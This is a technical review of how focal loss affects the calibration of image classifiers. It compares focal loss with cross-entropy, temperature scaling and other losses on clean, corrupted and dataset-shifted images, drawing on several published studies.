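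With γ = 0 both gradient factors are 1, so q = η and the prediction is correct. Now take γ = 2 and q = 0.8. The factors are g(0.2, 2) = 1.155 and g(0.8, 2) = 0.111, so the right-hand side is 4 × 1.155/0.111, or about 41.5, which gives η = 0.976. So when 97.6% of the images are positive, the prediction with the lowest focal loss is only 0.80. Each positive image pushes q up at about a ninth of its normal strength, while each negative image pushes it down at slightly more than full strength, so the many positives and few negatives balance at 0.80.

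The table gives the true probability behind several loss-minimizing predictions.

| Prediction | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.976 | 0.994 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.997 | 0.9997 |

Focal loss need not reduce accuracy. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that the prediction that minimizes it ranks the classes in order of their true probabilities, so the model still predicts the most probable class. Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026), in *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy*, add that this prediction is unique and, as γ grows, approaches equal probabilities for all classes with nonzero true probability.

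With two classes, the prediction that minimizes focal loss is underconfident unless the true probabilities are 50–50 or one class is certain. With many classes it can also be overconfident, but only when its largest probability is below 0.5. For example, with 1,000 classes and γ = 3, if the predicted probability is 0.05 for the top class and the other classes share the rest equally, the top class's true probability is 0.041. This error is small, and a classifier rarely has such low confidence on clean photographs, though it might on badly damaged ones.

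### Recovering the true probability

Because the error follows a known formula, it can be undone. Charoenphakdee and colleagues divide each class's probability by its gradient factor and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\eta_k = \frac{q_k / g(q_k,\gamma)}{\sum_j q_j / g(q_j,\gamma)}$$

For the prediction of 0.8 and 0.2 with γ = 2, the division gives 7.18 and 0.173, which rescale to 0.976 and 0.024. The formula has no parameters to fit and never changes the predicted class.

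On synthetic data with three classes and known probabilities, networks trained with focal loss found the right class but gave it too low a probability. The formula brought their calibration error close to zero. Temperature scaling also reduced the error, but left a large part of it.

The formula gave mixed results on real photographs. It improved the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but made it worse on CIFAR-10. Overfitting may explain the CIFAR-10 result. Overfitting raises confidence and focal loss lowers it, so the two errors partly cancel until the formula removes the one caused by focal loss.

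Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested this idea by changing how much the networks could overfit. If focal loss works by cancelling overconfidence, a network that overfits more should need a higher γ. Among the values 0 to 3, these gave the lowest ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images:

| Network | Training images | Best γ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | all | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | all | 1 |
| ResNet-110 | all | 2 |
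| ResNet-110 | a tenth | 3 |

The smallest network was best calibrated with plain cross-entropy. The best γ was higher for deeper networks and for smaller training sets, as the cancelling account predicts. Focal loss also did worse than cross-entropy on most of 30 further datasets, so it is not inherently well calibrated.

### Underconfident in training, calibrated in testing

Komisarenko and Kull prove that focal loss is a proper loss applied to transformed probabilities, and that the transformation is the same one Charoenphakdee and colleagues had found. Training with focal loss is therefore equivalent to adding a fixed layer after the softmax to raise confidence, training the combined model with a proper loss, and then removing the layer.

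With the layer in place, the network should be roughly calibrated on its training images and overconfident on test images, as networks trained with cross-entropy usually are. Removing the layer lowers confidence on all images, so the network is underconfident on its training images. On test images, the calibration generalization gap offsets some or all of this underconfidence.

Mukhoti and colleagues note that when each image has a single label, focal loss, like cross-entropy, is lowest at p = 1. A network that fitted every training label perfectly would therefore not be underconfident on those labels. Real training stops before that point, and the two-class table shows how much difference this makes. With γ = 3, the layer would turn a confidence of 0.90 into 0.9997, so a softmax output of 90% on a training label can correspond to near certainty by the standard of the proper loss.

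For two classes, the extra layer is almost the same as temperature scaling with a T below 1. Komisarenko and Kull fitted the relation

$$\frac{1}{T} \approx 0.95\,\gamma + 0.85$$

and the two transformations never differed by more than 0.001 in probability. With γ = 2, T is 0.36. The match is looser for three or four classes, with differences of up to 8 percentage points at high γ, and the effect is weaker. At γ = 3 the closest temperature is 0.27 for two classes, 0.35 for three and 0.44 for four.

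In this explanation, two temperatures multiply. A network trained with cross-entropy typically needs a temperature T of 2 to 2.5 on held-out images. Focal loss at common values of γ already contributes a factor of 0.4 to 0.5, so the product is about 1 and no further scaling is needed.

This assumes that overfitting inflates the logits by the same factor under both losses. If so, the ratio of the two fitted temperatures should depend on γ and the number of classes, but not on how much a network overfits. Two studies fitted temperatures to ResNet-50s by minimising ECE on clean held-out images, so their results allow a rough check of this prediction.

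| Dataset | Study | T, cross-entropy | T, focal loss with γ = 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mukhoti and colleagues | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | Komisarenko and Kull | 1.72 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mukhoti and colleagues | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Komisarenko and Kull | 1.45 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Mukhoti and colleagues | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Komisarenko and Kull | 1.40 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

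On CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy networks needed quite different temperatures, but the ratios are nearly equal. They agree less closely on CIFAR-100. Still, γ = 3 seems to shrink the logits by a fairly stable factor, and by less when there are more classes. This shrinkage can be too large. In the table, Komisarenko and Kull's CIFAR-10 network with γ = 3 needed a temperature of 0.77, so it was underconfident on clean images.

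Komisarenko and Kull's transformation can lower the top probability, although they state that it never does. In the 1,000-class example above, the top probability falls from 0.05 to 0.041. Their claim holds for confident predictions, and their explanation doesn't depend on the exceptions.

### What this predicts for corrupted images

The offset from focal loss depends on γ, which stays fixed after training. Komisarenko and Kull's account therefore implies that if γ suits the gap between confidence and accuracy on clean images, the offset should be too small wherever corruption widens that gap. They trained and tested only on clean images, so they did not test this prediction.

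The CIFAR-10 networks of Mukhoti and colleagues needed temperatures of 2.5 with cross-entropy and 1.1 with focal loss. If some blur doubled the temperature each network needs, the cross-entropy network would need 5.0 and the focal loss network 2.2. Focal loss would still help a lot, but its logits under blur would be nearly as oversized as those of the cross-entropy network were on clean images. Cross-entropy followed by temperature scaling on clean images would do about as well as focal loss, since it would leave a factor of 2 uncorrected.

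When corruption lowers confidence more than accuracy, focal loss should make calibration worse. In the earlier one-feature example, an overfitted classifier with logits twice the correct size happens to be perfectly calibrated when the contrast is halved. If focal loss had corrected the doubling, the classifier would be underconfident by ten percentage points at that contrast.

Besides changing the scale of the logits, focal loss gives difficult training images a larger share of the influence on the weights. The network may therefore learn different features, and its accuracy and logits may respond differently to noise or blur. If so, its calibration on corrupted images could be better or worse than predicted, because the prediction assumes only a fixed change of scale.

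## Is focal loss better calibrated than cross-entropy on clean images?

Without recalibration, networks trained with focal loss usually have a much lower ECE on clean images than networks trained with cross-entropy. Temperature scaling removes most of that difference. Two studies found focal loss slightly better calibrated after scaling, and another found it slightly worse.

### The original comparison

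Mukhoti and colleagues trained four network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives the ECE in percent, before and after temperature scaling, for the ResNet-50s trained with cross-entropy and with FLSD-53, the schedule that varies γ.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy, raw | Cross-entropy, rescaled | FLSD-53, raw | FLSD-53, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.35 | 1.35 | 1.55 | 0.95 |
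| CIFAR-100 | 17.52 | 3.42 | 4.50 | 2.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 15.32 | 5.48 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

FLSD-53 lowered ECE without hurting accuracy. Test error was 4.95% with cross-entropy and 4.98% with FLSD-53 on CIFAR-10, 23.3% and 23.2% on CIFAR-100, and 49.8% and 49.1% on Tiny-ImageNet.

FLSD-53 had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in all nine combinations of network and dataset, before and after temperature scaling. Scaling cut its lead from 2.8 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, from 13.0 to 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and from 13.6 to 3.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. For one network on CIFAR-10, the lead after scaling was only 0.02 points. The confidence intervals that Mukhoti and colleagues computed by resampling mostly separated FLSD-53 from cross-entropy, especially before scaling, but they don't measure how much the results would change with a second training run.

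Another option is to keep cross-entropy and rescale the network's logits with a temperature fitted on held-out images. In the same results, this gave a lower ECE than unscaled FLSD-53 in six of the nine combinations. The main exception was Tiny-ImageNet, where temperature-scaled cross-entropy had an ECE of 5.48% and unscaled FLSD-53 had 1.76%.

The Brier score also did well as a training loss in Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments. Its raw ECE for the ResNet-50s was 1.82% on CIFAR-10, 6.52% on CIFAR-100 and 4.44% on Tiny-ImageNet, and it beat FLSD-53 in two of the nine combinations. The Brier score is proper, so good raw calibration doesn't require an improper loss. A likely reason for the result is that the Brier score's slope, like focal loss's, shrinks faster than cross-entropy's as the network becomes confident. With two classes and a large lead m of the correct logit, the slope is about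 4e^(−2m), compared with e^(−m) for cross-entropy. The lead therefore grows about half as fast, as it does under focal loss with γ = 1. Networks trained with the Brier score were less accurate in some cases, with an error of 53.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, and after scaling it beat cross-entropy in only four of the nine combinations.

### Do overconfident networks recalibrate better?

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, object that raw ECE is the wrong thing to improve, because a loss that holds confidence down during training may leave a network harder to recalibrate afterwards. They trained 32-layer ResNets five times with each loss and fitted temperatures on held-out images. ECE and accuracy are in percent.

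| Dataset | Loss | Accuracy | ECE, raw | ECE, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | cross-entropy | 95.0 | 3.03 | 0.72 |
| SVHN | focal, γ = 1 | 94.8 | 1.01 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | cross-entropy | 90.5 | 6.43 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | focal, γ = 3 | 87.8 | 3.00 | 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | cross-entropy | 64.6 | 19.53 | 1.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | focal, γ = 5 | 60.4 | 2.34 | 2.14 |

Focal loss was better calibrated than cross-entropy on all three datasets before scaling, but worse on all three afterwards. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing and a penalty on large logits did even worse than focal loss after scaling, with ECEs of 2.54% and 2.71%. Cross-entropy was also best calibrated with histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of held-out images in the same confidence bin.

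### What a temperature cannot restore

Wang and colleagues think these losses destroy information about how hard each image is. In a made-up example with two classes, half of the test images are easy, and a network gets 99% of them right. The other half are hard, and it gets 70% right.

Network A's predicted class leads by 9.19 logits on easy images and 1.69 on hard ones. Its confidences are 0.9999 and 0.845, and its ECE is 7.7%. A temperature of 2 halves both leads and produces confidences of 0.99 and 0.70, which equal its accuracies on the two groups.

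Network B has the same accuracy but gives every image a lead of 1.69. Its confidence is always 0.845, the same as its accuracy, so its ECE is 0 without any scaling. But its confidence no longer separates easy images from hard ones, and no temperature or other adjustment of that confidence can fix this. The lost information does not affect ECE but raises cross-entropy, which is 0.43 for B and 0.33 for A after scaling. The cross-entropy that remains after the best possible recalibration is the refinement error, which is higher for B.

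A loss can also do milder damage by keeping the order of the confidences but distorting their spacing. Suppose network C has a lead of 3 on easy images and 1.5 on hard ones. A temperature of 0.65 would correct the easy images but raise the confidence on the hard ones to 0.91, so no single temperature suits both groups. Histogram binning could still correct C, because the two groups have different confidences.

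The higher rescaled ECE of focal loss is therefore a sign of distorted spacing, and only indirect evidence of lost information. The same caution applies to an argument for focal loss based on Mukhoti and colleagues' report that, after temperature scaling, their focal loss networks are more confident than their cross-entropy networks. Two calibrated networks with the same accuracy must have the same average confidence, so focal loss would then have an advantage only if its confidences better separated right predictions from wrong ones.

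To look for lost information directly, Wang and colleagues recorded when the network learned each training image, meaning the epoch from which it classified the image correctly until the end of training. They treated images learned late as hard and compared the largest logits of images learned at different times. These logits covered a wide range under cross-entropy. Under the other losses, the range was narrower and the logits of early and late images largely overlapped, especially with label smoothing and the logit penalty. The overlap matters more than the narrow range, because dividing all logits by ten would also narrow the range without losing any information. The overlap was less pronounced under focal loss.

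Label smoothing can cause such overlap by giving easy and hard images the same target. With ten classes and a strength of 0.05, the target is 0.955 for the correct class and 0.005 for each of the others. A network that fits these targets puts the correct class's logit 5.25 above each of the others for every training image. Focal loss sets no common target below 1. For two classes, it also changes the best prediction in nearly the same way as a change of temperature, which would leave the spacing almost intact.

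### Why the studies disagree

Mukhoti and colleagues' results support the objection for label smoothing but not for focal loss. In all nine combinations, label smoothing had a higher rescaled ECE than cross-entropy, and the focal loss variant FLSD-53 had a lower one.

The focal loss networks of Wang and colleagues were also at a disadvantage because they were 2.6 points less accurate than the cross-entropy networks on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. Those of Mukhoti and colleagues were about as accurate as their cross-entropy networks. Wang and colleagues chose γ from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 by raw ECE on the test images. This favors focal loss before scaling, but the γ with the best raw ECE may not be the best one after scaling. On CIFAR-10, the network with γ = 3 needed a temperature of 0.76, so focal loss had made it underconfident.

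A smaller γ might not have reversed the result, though. Wang and colleagues also tried the opposite of focal loss, which gives confident images more weight:

$$-(1+p)^{\bar\gamma}\,\ln p$$

With an exponent of 3, an image with p near 1 has about eight times as much influence on the weights as under cross-entropy. As expected, this inverse focal loss raised the raw ECE in most cases. After temperature scaling, its ECE was lower than that of cross-entropy on both CIFAR datasets. With histogram binning, its ECE was still lower on CIFAR-100, but higher on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

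If a loss does better with one recalibration method and worse with another, it doesn't clearly preserve more information. The experiments show that recalibration can produce good predictions even when the raw ones are severely overconfident, but they are much weaker evidence that engineers should aim for overconfidence.

### Ten runs per loss

Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Towards Accurate and Calibrated Classification*, repeated much of the original comparison with ten runs for each loss. They used a more flexible recalibration method, which sorts held-out images by confidence into 15 groups of equal size and fits a separate temperature to each. The table shows the average ECE in percent for their ResNet-50s before and after recalibration.

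| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.25 → 0.66 | 17.49 → 1.75 | 16.52 → 1.59 |
| Brier score | 2.00 → 0.70 | 4.73 → 1.52 | 3.89 → 0.82 |
| FLSD-53 | 1.53 → 0.67 | 5.40 → 1.69 | 1.82 → 0.94 |
| Adaptive focal loss | 0.83 → 0.67 | 1.71 → 1.39 | 2.69 → 0.83 |
| Generative Cross-Entropy | 3.25 → 0.66 | 11.23 → 1.50 | 4.29 → 1.19 |

The ECE values for cross-entropy and FLSD-53 before recalibration are close to those from 2020, so the advantage of focal loss without recalibration is well established for these networks. After recalibration, FLSD-53 had the lower ECE in eight of ten combinations of network and image dataset, but never by more than 0.65 points.

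Adaptive focal loss, a later variant, had the lowest raw ECE on both CIFAR datasets. It adjusts γ during training according to calibration on held-out images, so its raw predictions already have some of the benefit that other networks get from temperature scaling after training.

Zhan and colleagues also varied the number of groups for the CIFAR-10 networks. With five groups, the ECE was 1.28% for cross-entropy and 0.73% for FLSD-53. With 15 groups, it was 0.66% and 0.67%. Apparently, the cross-entropy network's confidences were spaced in a way that 15 groups could correct well but five could not. The focal loss network was therefore easier to recalibrate here, which is the opposite of what the objection by Wang and colleagues would predict.

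Zhan and colleagues write that variants of focal loss typically reduce accuracy, but their own results for FLSD-53 are mixed. On CIFAR-10, three of the four networks made slightly more errors with FLSD-53 than with cross-entropy. On a small set of measurements from brain scans, the error was 37.9% with FLSD-53 and 36.8% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, all six networks made fewer errors with FLSD-53. The ResNet-50's error on Tiny-ImageNet, for example, was 49.4% with FLSD-53 and 50.9% with cross-entropy.

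### A proper alternative

Generative Cross-Entropy, the loss that Zhan and colleagues propose, compares the images in a training batch with one another:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ln\frac{p^{(i)}_{y_i}}{\sum_j p^{(j)}_{y_i}}$$

Here p^i is a probability for image i, y_i is its label, and N is the number of images. Cross-entropy is lower when a picture of a cat gets a high "cat" probability. The new loss is lower when that picture gets a large share of all the "cat" probability in the batch, so giving every image a high "cat" probability doesn't lower it.

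The main strength of Zhan and colleagues' loss is accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it had the lowest error of all the losses for every network. With the ResNet-50, its error was 21.5%, compared with 22.4% for both cross-entropy and FLSD-53. On Tiny-ImageNet its error was no lower than that of cross-entropy. Its raw ECE was lower than that of cross-entropy everywhere, but well above that of FLSD-53. Zhan and colleagues used the published settings for the other losses and did not retune them, but this matters little here because most of those settings came from the same datasets.

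Zhan and colleagues prove that the loss is strictly proper, meaning only the true probabilities minimise it. With one label per image, the proof requires every class to appear in the data. But training uses batches of 128 images, and a random batch from Tiny-ImageNet lacks about half of the 200 classes. If the network moved a tenth of the probability on each image to the missing classes, all the other probabilities would shrink by the same factor, and the loss would not change.

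A batch therefore doesn't lower the probability of classes it lacks, which may largely explain why the loss lowers confidence. The loss reduced the ResNet-50's raw ECE by 24% on CIFAR-10, where almost every batch contains all the classes, by 36% on CIFAR-100 and by 74% on Tiny-ImageNet. Training with larger batches would test this explanation.

### An extra class for "unknown"

*Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the focal factor and adds an "unknown" output to the network. When a wrong class has a higher probability than "unknown", an extra term can push the "unknown" probability up. The loss also replaces the fixed label with a running average that includes the network's own earlier predictions. The table compares Socrates loss with focal loss and rescaled cross-entropy by ECE in percent.

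| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy, rescaled | Focal loss, raw | Socrates Loss, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 4.67 | 6.27 | 4.39 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 1.57 | 4.77 | 2.49 |
| Food-101, ResNet-34 | 2.26 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 3.03 | 7.48 | 3.45 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 2.90 | 6.49 | 2.86 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 1.83 | 8.87 | 4.10 |

Socrates Loss beat focal loss in every row, though only slightly on the food-photo dataset Food-101. The SVHN result for focal loss is not meaningful because some runs must have failed. Its accuracy averaged 66%, with a standard deviation of 42 points.

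Tuning may explain part of the lead. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues searched 32 combinations of settings for their own loss and six for focal loss.

Socrates Loss was better calibrated than cross-entropy with temperature scaling in three of the six rows and worse in the other three, with accuracy within about a point in each. When each loss is paired with the recalibration method that gives the lowest test ECE, Socrates Loss has the lower ECE in five of the six rows, but by less than 0.4 points in four of those.

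Temperature scaling increased the calibration error of Socrates Loss in every row, for example from 2.86% to 7.19% for the ResNet-110. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute this to the method being designed for overconfident networks. But a temperature below 1 corrects underconfidence, as it did for ConvNeXt on ImageNet, and a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Something else must have gone wrong, perhaps in how the extra class affected the fit.

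### When do the raw predictions matter?

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues give two reasons to care about calibration before any recalibration. Recalibration needs labelled images that the network has not trained on, and it doesn't change the weights, which someone else might later fine-tune for a new task. In these situations, focal loss and the Brier score have a clear advantage over cross-entropy.

A shortage of labelled images is a fairly weak reason to choose focal loss over temperature scaling. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a small held-out set was enough for temperature scaling to reach a low ECE. Choosing γ for focal loss also takes held-out images. The best γ in those experiments fell as the training set grew, and a small change in γ could raise the ECE considerably.

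Settings that work on one dataset may not work on another. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) measured the ECE of 117,702 trained networks, covering 39,234 convolutional designs on each of three datasets. They varied the architecture but not the loss. Designs that were well calibrated on CIFAR-10 were hardly more likely than others to be well calibrated on CIFAR-100. Among the thousand most accurate designs, calibration rankings on CIFAR-10 and on a shrunken version of ImageNet were negatively correlated. Most comparisons of losses involve only a handful of networks, so a lead of a few tenths of a point after recalibration is a poor reason to choose one loss over another for a new dataset. It is safer to train with both losses, rescale both networks and compare them on held-out images from that dataset.

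## Does changing the loss help on corrupted images?

Focal loss lowers the calibration error on corrupted images, but more than half of the error usually remains. Cross-entropy followed by recalibration does about as well. On images from new sources, such as a different hospital or scanner, no loss has a consistent advantage over cross-entropy after recalibration.

### Separating noisy images from clean ones

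Mukhoti and colleagues, who proposed focal loss for calibration, used corrupted images only to test whether a network's outputs could be used to distinguish them from clean ones. Using networks trained on CIFAR-10, they compared clean test images with images under the strongest level of Gaussian noise. For a 110-layer ResNet, the AUROC was 77.5% with cross-entropy, 72.2% with label smoothing, 84.1% with the Brier score and 85.1% with FLSD-53, the focal loss schedule.

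These figures cover one corruption at one severity, and they don't measure calibration. But the improvement suggests that focal loss changes more than the scale of the logits. Rescaling the logits can't change the order of the confidences with two classes, and usually changes it only a little with ten, so an increase of almost eight points probably requires different features. The Brier score did nearly as well, so the benefit isn't specific to focal loss.

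Mukhoti and colleagues also reported that networks trained with focal loss were better at detecting OOD images (house numbers from SVHN). In *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, Horowitz and Gal (2026) found instead that focal loss lowered the AUROC from 93.6% to 90.0% for a ResNet-50 and from 90.0% to 87.2% for a WideResNet, a design with fewer but wider layers. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, however, it raised the ResNet-50's AUROC from 74.6% to 80.8% and left the WideResNet's almost unchanged.

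The results may disagree because Horowitz and Gal kept each network from the epoch with the lowest NLL on held-out images. Their cross-entropy networks may therefore have overfitted less than those of Mukhoti and colleagues. Whatever the reason, focal loss isn't a dependable way to detect OOD images.

### Images from new sources

The largest comparison of losses on shifted images is by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They avoided software-made corruptions, because results on those don't always carry over to real changes in images. Their eight tasks were:

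- two sets of photographs in which the test images come from different subgroups of each class
- wildlife photographs from new locations
- photographs for training, with clip art, paintings and sketches for testing
- chest X-rays from another source
- eye photographs from other countries and cameras
- mammograms from other scanners
- tissue slides with different staining

As with corrupted images, the pictures look different but their labels are still correct. In four of the tasks, the class frequencies also change, which can worsen calibration by itself.

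Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 networks. They trained six designs from random weights and fine-tuned four or five pretrained networks for each task. Given these numbers, there can have been only one training run per combination of network, task and loss, so the evidence comes from averages over designs rather than repeated runs.

They compared five ways of training: cross-entropy, focal loss, label smoothing, entropy regularization, and label smoothing together with entropy regularization. Entropy regularization subtracts a multiple of the entropy of the predicted probabilities from the loss:

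$$-\ln p - \alpha\,H(\hat p)$$

where p is the probability of the correct class. Spread-out probabilities have higher entropy, so they lower the loss. Unlike focal loss, this term also depends on how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes.

Roschewitz and colleagues set α to 0.1 and the label smoothing strength to 0.05 for every task, which gave the best average calibration on unshifted images. They didn't tune these values on shifted images because an engineer wouldn't have those in advance.

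### Before recalibration

For networks trained from scratch without recalibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularization gave the lowest ECE on shifted images in seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score in six. Focal loss therefore had the lowest ECE in at most one task. In the two subgroup tasks, the combination's ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was similar for all the losses.

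Neither label smoothing nor entropy regularization was as consistent alone. The training targets suggest why. For an image with one label and ten possible classes, cross-entropy is lowest at a confidence of 1. The other losses are lowest at these confidences:

| Loss | Confidence with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Entropy regularization, α = 0.1 | 0.9996 |
| Label smoothing, strength 0.05 | 0.955 |
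| Both together | 0.921 |

Entropy regularization alone barely lowers the network's confidence. As p approaches 1, its effect on the logits weakens, but so does the opposing effect of cross-entropy, and the two balance only when the correct class's logit is 10 above the others. Label smoothing keeps confidence lower, where the entropy term still has some effect. Adding that term then lowers the confidence that minimizes the loss by about three more percentage points.

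A loss that lowers confidence on every image can lower it too much on unshifted ones. Roschewitz and colleagues found that, in five of the eight tasks, methods with lower ECE on shifted images often had higher ECE on unshifted images. This fits the offset explanation of focal loss, in which a fixed reduction in confidence can't suit both kinds of image.

### After recalibration

After recalibration, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy on shifted images. Roschewitz and colleagues compared the methods across all designs and tasks, and for nearly every recalibration method they found no statistically significant differences between losses. They conclude that a special loss is unnecessary if the model will be recalibrated anyway.

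That advice seems sound, although the test can't prove that the losses are equivalent. It compared dozens of combinations of loss and recalibration method at once, so it had to be strict and could have missed a small advantage.

The choice of images for recalibration mattered more than the training loss. Besides ordinary temperature scaling, Roschewitz and colleagues tried a version that adds photographs of textures to the held-out images. The textures belong to none of the C classes, so their target probability is 1/C for every class. Spread-out predictions fit these targets better, which pushes the fitted temperature up. Adding about one texture for every ten held-out images worked well in most tasks.

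This change improved calibration on shifted images in all eight tasks, even for mammograms and X-rays, which don't resemble photographs of textures. But it also raised the ECE on some unshifted test sets, sometimes substantially. Tomani and colleagues found the same drawback on ImageNet when they fitted a temperature on noisy images.

Roschewitz and colleagues also tested a method that computes a separate temperature for each image. It had done well on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C in earlier work, but it uses textures too. When ordinary temperature scaling used the same textures, the two methods performed about equally well. Some of the advantage claimed for per-image temperatures may therefore come from the extra data.

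On shifted images, networks trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularization but not recalibrated did not differ significantly from networks recalibrated with textures, probably because both approaches lower confidence more than clean images require. Someone who can't recalibrate a network can get much of the benefit through training, but recalibration with textures is easier to adjust later.

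### Does pretraining change the ranking?

The losses ranked similarly for networks fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. Without recalibration, label smoothing plus entropy regularization gave the best calibration on shifted images in six of the eight tasks, but in three of those six it worsened calibration on unshifted images.

Pretraining had a larger effect than the loss. The fine-tuned networks were much better calibrated on shifted images than networks trained from scratch, whatever the recalibration method. A pretrained Vision Transformer was also better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, so size doesn't explain the difference. Among the networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated.

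### ECE on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C

Horowitz and Gal directly compare focal loss with cross-entropy on images corrupted by software. They report the average ECE over five severities and 15 types of corruption, or 14 types for Tiny-ImageNet-C. The table gives the ECE in percent, without recalibration, first on clean images and then on corrupted ones.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Label smoothing |
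|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 2.46 → 15.89 | 1.14 → 8.89 | 3.98 → 13.83 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 2.75 → 17.43 | 0.78 → 10.68 | 1.64 → 14.35 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 5.90 → 21.36 | 2.73 → 12.83 | 1.39 → 16.48 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 8.19 → 25.46 | 1.87 → 16.13 | 3.41 → 17.77 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5.75 → 22.21 | 3.12 → 13.88 | 4.63 → 15.24 |

Focal loss had the lowest ECE of the three losses on corrupted images in every row. ECE was 37 to 44% lower with focal loss than with cross-entropy, and 13 to 31% lower with label smoothing than with cross-entropy.

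On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, the focal loss networks were within about a point of the cross-entropy networks in accuracy, so the improvement must come mainly from their confidence. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, focal loss was less accurate than cross-entropy, at 22.5% compared with 24.7%. Its NLL of 4.03 was better than cross-entropy's 4.16 but worse than label smoothing's 3.89. Its low ECE there therefore makes its predictions look better than they were.

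Good calibration on clean images did little to prevent poor calibration on corrupted ones. The CIFAR-10 WideResNet trained with focal loss had an ECE of 0.78% on clean images but 10.68% on corrupted ones. With label smoothing, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 was worse calibrated on clean images than with cross-entropy, but better calibrated on corrupted ones. It was probably underconfident on the clean images.

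### Does the advantage shrink as images get worse?

If the offset explanation is right, focal loss should correct too little of the overconfidence wherever corruption widens the gap between confidence and accuracy. Comparing results on clean images with averages over all corruption severities gives a rough test, though the averages don't show what happens at each severity level.

Focal loss had a larger advantage over cross-entropy on corrupted images than on clean ones for all five networks, measured in percentage points. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the advantage grew from 1.3 points on clean images to 7.0 on corrupted ones. As a share of the cross-entropy network's error, however, the advantage shrank for all five networks, from between 46 and 77% on clean images to between 37 and 44% on corrupted ones.

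Scaling the logits by a fixed factor can produce both trends. Suppose a two-class network trained with cross-entropy gives its predicted class a logit that is higher than the other by 6 on clean images, 3 on moderately corrupted ones and 1.5 on severely corrupted ones. Suppose also that training with focal loss instead halves all three differences without changing the accuracy.

| Images | Accuracy | Confidence, cross-entropy | Confidence, focal loss | Gap, cross-entropy | Gap, focal loss | Reduction in gap |
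|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 99.8% | 95.3% | 4.8 | 0.3 | 95% |
| Moderate | 75% | 95.3% | 81.8% | 20.3 | 6.8 | 67% |
| Severe | 55% | 81.8% | 67.9% | 26.8 | 12.9 | 52% |

Halving the logits lowers confidence by only 4.5 points on clean images, because the softmax is nearly saturated, but by 13.5 points on moderately corrupted images, because confidence starts further below 100%. From moderate to severe corruption, focal loss's advantage over cross-entropy hardly changes, while its remaining overconfidence almost doubles.

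The measurements are compatible with the offset explanation but don't prove it. Different features could have produced the same averages, and the AUROC results suggest that focal loss changes the features somewhat. A much better test would be to report ECE separately for each severity, with and without temperature scaling fitted on clean images. If focal loss only rescales the logits, temperature scaling should remove its advantage at every severity.

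### Losses that aim at calibration directly

Horowitz and Gal also tested losses that add a penalty for poor calibration on the training images. One of these penalties, MMCE, is a smooth estimate of calibration error that gradient descent can reduce. On CIFAR-10-C, MMCE matched or beat focal loss, with an ECE of 8.80% for the ResNet-50 and 9.48% for the WideResNet. On CIFAR-100-C, the same two architectures had ECEs of 21.44% and 24.04%, hardly better than with cross-entropy.

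It's surprising that such a penalty works, because Carrell and colleagues found that networks are usually already calibrated on their training images, which would leave the penalty little to correct. It's unclear why it helped on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, designed a loss specifically for shifted images. They sort the predictions in each training batch by whether they are right and whether the network is certain, meaning that the entropy is below a threshold. The aim is to raise the share of predictions that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain:

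$$\text{AvU} = \frac{n_{\text{right, certain}} + n_{\text{wrong, uncertain}}}{n}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this share, computed with smooth approximations of the counts so that gradient descent can minimize it. Krishnan and Tickoo add it to variational inference and report better calibration under shift than existing methods.

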